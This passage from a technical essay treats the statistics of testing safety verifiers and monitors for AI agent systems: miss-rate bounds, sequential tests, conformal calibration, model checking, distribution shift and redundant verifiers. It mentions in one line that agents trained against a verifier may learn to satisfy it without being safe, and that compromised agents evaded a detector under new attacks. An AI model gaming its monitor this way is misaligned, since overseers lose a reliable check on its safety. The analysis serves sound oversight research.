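These bounds assume that the team did not choose the test after seeing the results, as Zhu and colleagues did with their random seeds. Testing many versions of a verifier causes the same problem. If a team tests 20 versions on 3,000 fresh unsafe cases each, and every version misses exactly 0.1%, there is a 64% chance that at least one shows no misses. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, handle this by dividing the permitted error probability among the tests. Dividing 5% among 20 versions allows each test at most a 0.25% chance of wrongly passing a version,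 which requires about 6,000 unsafe cases per version.

### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

A team that fixes the number of cases in advance may test a bad verifier for much longer than necessary. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed, can stop after any case. Phan and colleagues used it to test whether missed violations make up at most 0.2% of all samples. The test compares two possibilities, a good classifier with misses on 0.1% of samples and a bad one with misses on 0.3%:

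1. It starts with a ratio of 1, which represents how much better the results fit the bad classifier than the good one.
2. After each sample without a miss, it multiplies the ratio by 0.997/0.999, or about 0.998.
3. After each miss, it multiplies the ratio by 0.003/0.001, or 3.
4. It accepts the classifier when the ratio falls to 1/99 and rejects it when the ratio reaches 99. These limits keep the probability of each kind of wrong decision at about 1%.

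The test accepts after 2,293 samples if there are no misses, and one miss adds about 550 samples. It rejects if five misses occur within the first 450 samples. Phan and colleagues' main network passed after about 2,300 samples on three systems and 2,900 on the neuron model, which is consistent with one miss on the neuron model and none on the others. Only three of 48 such tests of accuracy and misses needed more than 10,000 samples.

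Half of the samples were unsafe, so a limit of 0.2% of all samples allows a miss rate of 0.4% on unsafe samples. The 1% error probability applies to classifiers with misses on at least 0.3% of all samples, a miss rate of 0.6%. A classifier whose rate falls between the two rates being compared can pass or fail. To test a miss rate of 0.1%, a team could compare 0.01% with 0.1% using only unsafe cases, and would need about 5,100 of them if the verifier missed none.

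### Choosing the threshold from unsafe cases

Conformal calibration uses unsafe cases to set a classifier's threshold. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, applied it to a monitor that warns test pilots before an aircraft exceeds a limit on sideways acceleration. The monitor gives each moment of a flight a score, and low scores indicate danger. The calibration works as follows:

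1. They simulate a manoeuvre with random aircraft parameters until they have N = 50 runs that exceed the limit.
2. They compute each run's score a quarter of a second before the violation and sort the 50 scores from lowest to highest.
3. For a permitted miss rate ε, they use the k-th score as the threshold, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
4. In flight, the monitor raises an alarm if the score is at or below the threshold.

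If a new unsafe run comes from the same source as the 50, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 positions before, between and after theirs. For a permitted miss rate of 10%, k is 46, so the monitor misses the new run only if its score falls in one of the five positions above the 46th score. The probability of this is 5/51, or 9.8%.

With 50 unsafe calibration cases, the lowest miss rate the method can support is 1/51, or about 2%, using the highest score as the threshold. A lower rate would require k = 51, but there are only 50 scores, so the monitor could meet its limit only by raising an alarm every time. In general, n calibration cases cannot support a miss rate below 1/(n + 1), so a rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 unsafe cases.

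Conformal calibration needs 999 cases for a 0.1% miss rate, about a third of what the rule of three requires, because its guarantee is weaker and holds only on average over the calibration sets the team might have collected. With 999 cases and the highest score as the threshold, the true miss rate of the team's own monitor still exceeds 0.1% with probability 0.999^999, or about 37%. Reducing this probability to 5% takes about 3,000 cases, the same number as the rule of three.

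The guarantee is also an average over unsafe cases, so a monitor with a 1% miss rate may miss every violation of a kind that makes up 1% of violations.

Feldman and colleagues calibrated ten monitors on different sets of 50 unsafe runs and tested them on 500 runs. The average miss rate stayed below the permitted rate. The method does not limit false alarms, so even a monitor with a useless score can meet the guarantee by raising an alarm almost every time.

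If a team calibrates on safe and unsafe cases together, the guarantee covers only the overall error rate. If 1% of cases are unsafe, the verifier could miss every violation and still have an overall error rate of 1%. Cairoli and colleagues recommend calibrating each class separately when one class is rare. They also warn that successive states of the same run break the method's main assumption, which is that the cases could equally well have come in any order. A thousand snapshots from one run are therefore much weaker evidence than a thousand separate runs.

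### Sampling the system's own runs

Statistical model checking estimates the probability of a violation without a classifier. It runs a model of the system many times, with random choices that follow the model's probabilities, and counts the runs that violate the property. The number of runs needed to estimate the probability to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, comes from the standard formula already applied to *ProbGuard*'s traces:

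`n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)`

About 18,400 runs are enough to estimate the probability of a violation to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence. This number is sufficient for any probability, including those near 50%, where samples vary most. A team that only wants to show that violations are rare needs fewer runs. If 3,000 runs contain no violation, the rule of three puts the probability below about 0.1% with 95% confidence.

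The number of runs does not depend on the number of states, so the method avoids state explosion. D'Argenio and colleagues note that it needs only constant memory and easily handles models with billions of states.

Random runs can miss rare schedules. In the flawed deployment lock with two agents, if each is equally likely to move next whenever both can, a run has a one in four chance of reaching the collision within four steps. Eleven runs have a more than 95% chance of finding it. If the collision happened only once in a million runs, the same chance of finding it would require 3 million runs. An exact checker would find the collision with the same search in either case.

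The method also needs a probability for every choice. If a model leaves open which agent moves next, many tools choose one at random, and the result then holds only for random scheduling. D'Argenio and colleagues instead sample many strategies, each of which fixes all the open choices. Sampling can find bad strategies, but it cannot rule out a worse, unsampled one that an attacker may find.

Statistical model checking can make a learned verifier unnecessary if the team wants to know how often one particular system fails, can simulate it with little compute, and can recognise a violation in a recorded run. The drone system in Farooq and Iqbal's study meets these conditions. It had roughly 20 collisions in 10,000 simulated episodes, which gives a 95% interval of 0.12% to 0.31% for the collision rate.

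A learned verifier is still useful when a verdict is needed quickly or when every case is a different system. If one run of an agent team takes ten minutes, 3,000 runs take 500 hours, which is too slow for deciding whether to allow the agents' next action.

### Missing labels and changed agents

Every bound on a miss rate depends on the labels. In the earlier example of 10,000 systems, the exact checker did not finish on 1,500, including 5 of the 100 unsafe ones. Even if the learned verifier catches the 95 violations that have labels, it may miss the other 5, which would make its true miss rate 5%. Testing more systems of the same kind would not rule this out.

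Cairoli and colleagues treat unknown verdicts as unsafe, which is cautious when the label determines whether an alarm is raised but can make a test result useless. If the verifier correctly clears 95% of the 1,495 safe systems that the checker did not finish, about 1,420 correct verdicts count as misses. The measured miss rate would be about 89%, even if the verifier missed no violations.

Wrong labels can also hide misses. Suppose the labelling program labels 1 in 1,000 unsafe cases as safe, and the learned verifier has picked up the same mistake. Those cases never enter the set of unsafe test cases, so the test can show no misses although the true miss rate is 0.1%. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini observe that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible, and that doubts about the program that judges the results then become more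 important.

Deployed agents also differ from the agents in the test. This is an example of distribution shift, a change in the kinds of cases that a classifier receives. If a new kind of violation makes up a share s of unsafe cases, then

`new miss rate = (1 − s) × old miss rate + s × miss rate on the new kind`

G-Safeguard, which detects compromised agents, missed about half of them when the attack was new. Suppose a verifier misses 0.1% of familiar violations and half of new ones. If only 1% of violations are new, its overall miss rate is about 0.6%, six times the 0.1% limit.

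Conformal methods can correct for some shifts by giving more weight to calibration cases that have become more common. But the team has to know how much more common they are, and weighting can't account for kinds of violation missing from the calibration set. Constructed unsafe cases may also be unrepresentative, because they may be easier or harder to detect than the violations real agents produce.

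A team can avoid some of these problems by regularly running an exact check on a random sample of the cases its verifier has cleared. If 30,000 cleared cases contain no violation, the risk that a cleared case contains one is below 1 in 10,000, and the team doesn't need to know the base rate. The result doesn't cover cases on which the exact check does not finish, and it becomes outdated when the agents change. Agents trained against a verifier may also learn to satisfy it without being safe.

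### Why testing cannot establish extremely low rates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli consider a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails, so seeing a single failure would take 1.1 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

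Engineers had hoped to shorten this testing by repairing each fault they found and extrapolating the improvement. In data that Butler and Finelli examined, one program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

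Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with a prior belief. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another t₀ hours. Such an observer therefore needs a billion hours of failure-free testing to have an even chance of a billion more. To expect a million hours without failure after only 1,000 hours of testing, an observer essentially has to believe in that figure from the start.

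The argument applies less strongly to many verifiers, because they can judge test cases much faster than real cases arrive. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a month, and can be tested in a tenth of a second per input, would need only 16 days of testing for the same target. A classifier that takes a millisecond per case could judge 3 million unsafe cases in 50 minutes. The obstacle is obtaining 3 million correctly labelled unsafe cases that resemble those in use. At $10 per label, they would cost $30 million, and more if some of the cases labelled turned out to be safe.

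In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini say that their argument does not set a fixed numerical limit. The claims a test can support depend on the system and the available evidence. But requirements had also become stricter. A planned British reactor needed a protection system that would fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for a reactor 20 years earlier.

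Standards have not resolved the problem. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest level, but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He adds that where they can, merely following a standard may lead them to overlook ways of reducing risk.

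### What prior belief can add

A Bayesian analysis can support stronger claims than a test alone, but only if the prior belief is well justified. If an observer initially considers every miss rate equally likely, the probability that the verifier misses the next unsafe case after catching n in a row is 1/(n + 2). For 3,000 cases, that is about 1 in 3,000. Another common prior, also meant to represent ignorance, gives about 1 in 6,000.

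Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that such conflicts are a reason to use whatever real information is available. They also warn that using the 95% upper bound out of caution can backfire in later calculations. A team that treats 3/n as the actual miss rate will expect three misses in the next n unsafe cases, while the first of these priors predicts one. The team may therefore reject a promising verifier in favour of a worse one that has been tested more.

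Experts can rarely specify a complete prior. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, examine what follows from a partial belief. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a verifier misses at most 0.1% of violations but has no opinion about the remaining 1%. In the worst case, the verifier then misses everything, so the overall probability of a miss could be as high as

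`0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 1.1%`

If a verifier misses none of 3,000 unsafe cases, the worst-case estimate of its miss rate falls to about 0.1%. More testing cannot lower this estimate further, because the expert's belief allows for a miss rate of exactly 0.1%.

A belief that the verifier may be perfect supports a stronger conclusion. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that a verifier never misses a violation, and has no opinion about its miss rate if it does miss some. After the same 3,000 clean cases, the probability of missing the next violation is at most about 1 in 76,000. This limit holds whatever the miss rate is, because a verifier with a moderately high rate would probably have failed the test, and one with a very low rate would rarely miss the next case.

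It is hard to justify believing that a neural classifier is perfect, since nothing in its training makes perfection likely. The belief is more reasonable for an exact checker, which may have no bugs. Littlewood and Strigini argue in 2011 that good development practices are evidence that a program is perfect, but do not show that it meets a particular failure rate. They also complain that nobody records how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. A related figure comes from the 2025 hardware competition, where 9 of 992 certificates were wrong. Even with such data, the conclusions may be modest. The thesis *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* finds some of its results very conservative and suggests that they could serve as a warning against less rigorous claims.

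### Two verifiers

If two verifiers each miss 0.1% of violations and their errors are independent, both miss the same violation only once in a million cases. Independence here means that a violation the first verifier misses is no harder than usual for the second. Only under that condition could two tests of 3,000 unsafe cases replace one test of 3 million.

Programs written by separate teams do not meet this condition. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of inputs, but the versions failed together far more often than independent errors would allow. Littlewood and Strigini explain in 1993 that this can happen even if the teams never influence each other, because some inputs are harder for everyone. If each verifier misses a violation x with probability q(x),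 and their errors are independent once x is given, then

`chance that both miss = average of q(x)² = (average of q(x))² + variance of q(x)`

Suppose 90% of violations are easy and two verifiers catch all of them, while each independently misses a tenth of the hard ones. Each verifier then has a miss rate of 1%. The share of violations that both miss is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%, ten times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying their miss rates.

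Testing cannot easily establish independence either. Butler and Finelli imagine program versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal the difference.

A team with two verifiers could collect the violations that the first one misses and test the second on those. If the second catches 29 out of 29, it probably misses fewer than 10% of the violations that the first one misses. But if the first misses only 0.1% of violations, finding those 29 takes about 29,000 unsafe cases. Testing both verifiers together to establish a joint miss rate of 0.01% takes about 30,000, so testing the second one separately requires almost as many cases.

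Multiplying the two verifiers' failure probabilities is easier to justify if the second verifier is an exact checker. Whether the checker has a bug does not depend on which case it receives, so the chance that both verifiers miss a violation is at most the learned verifier's miss rate times the probability that the checker has any bug. If these are 0.1% and 1%, the chance is at most 1 in 100,000. This bound applies only to cases the checker finishes and violations its formal model can represent.
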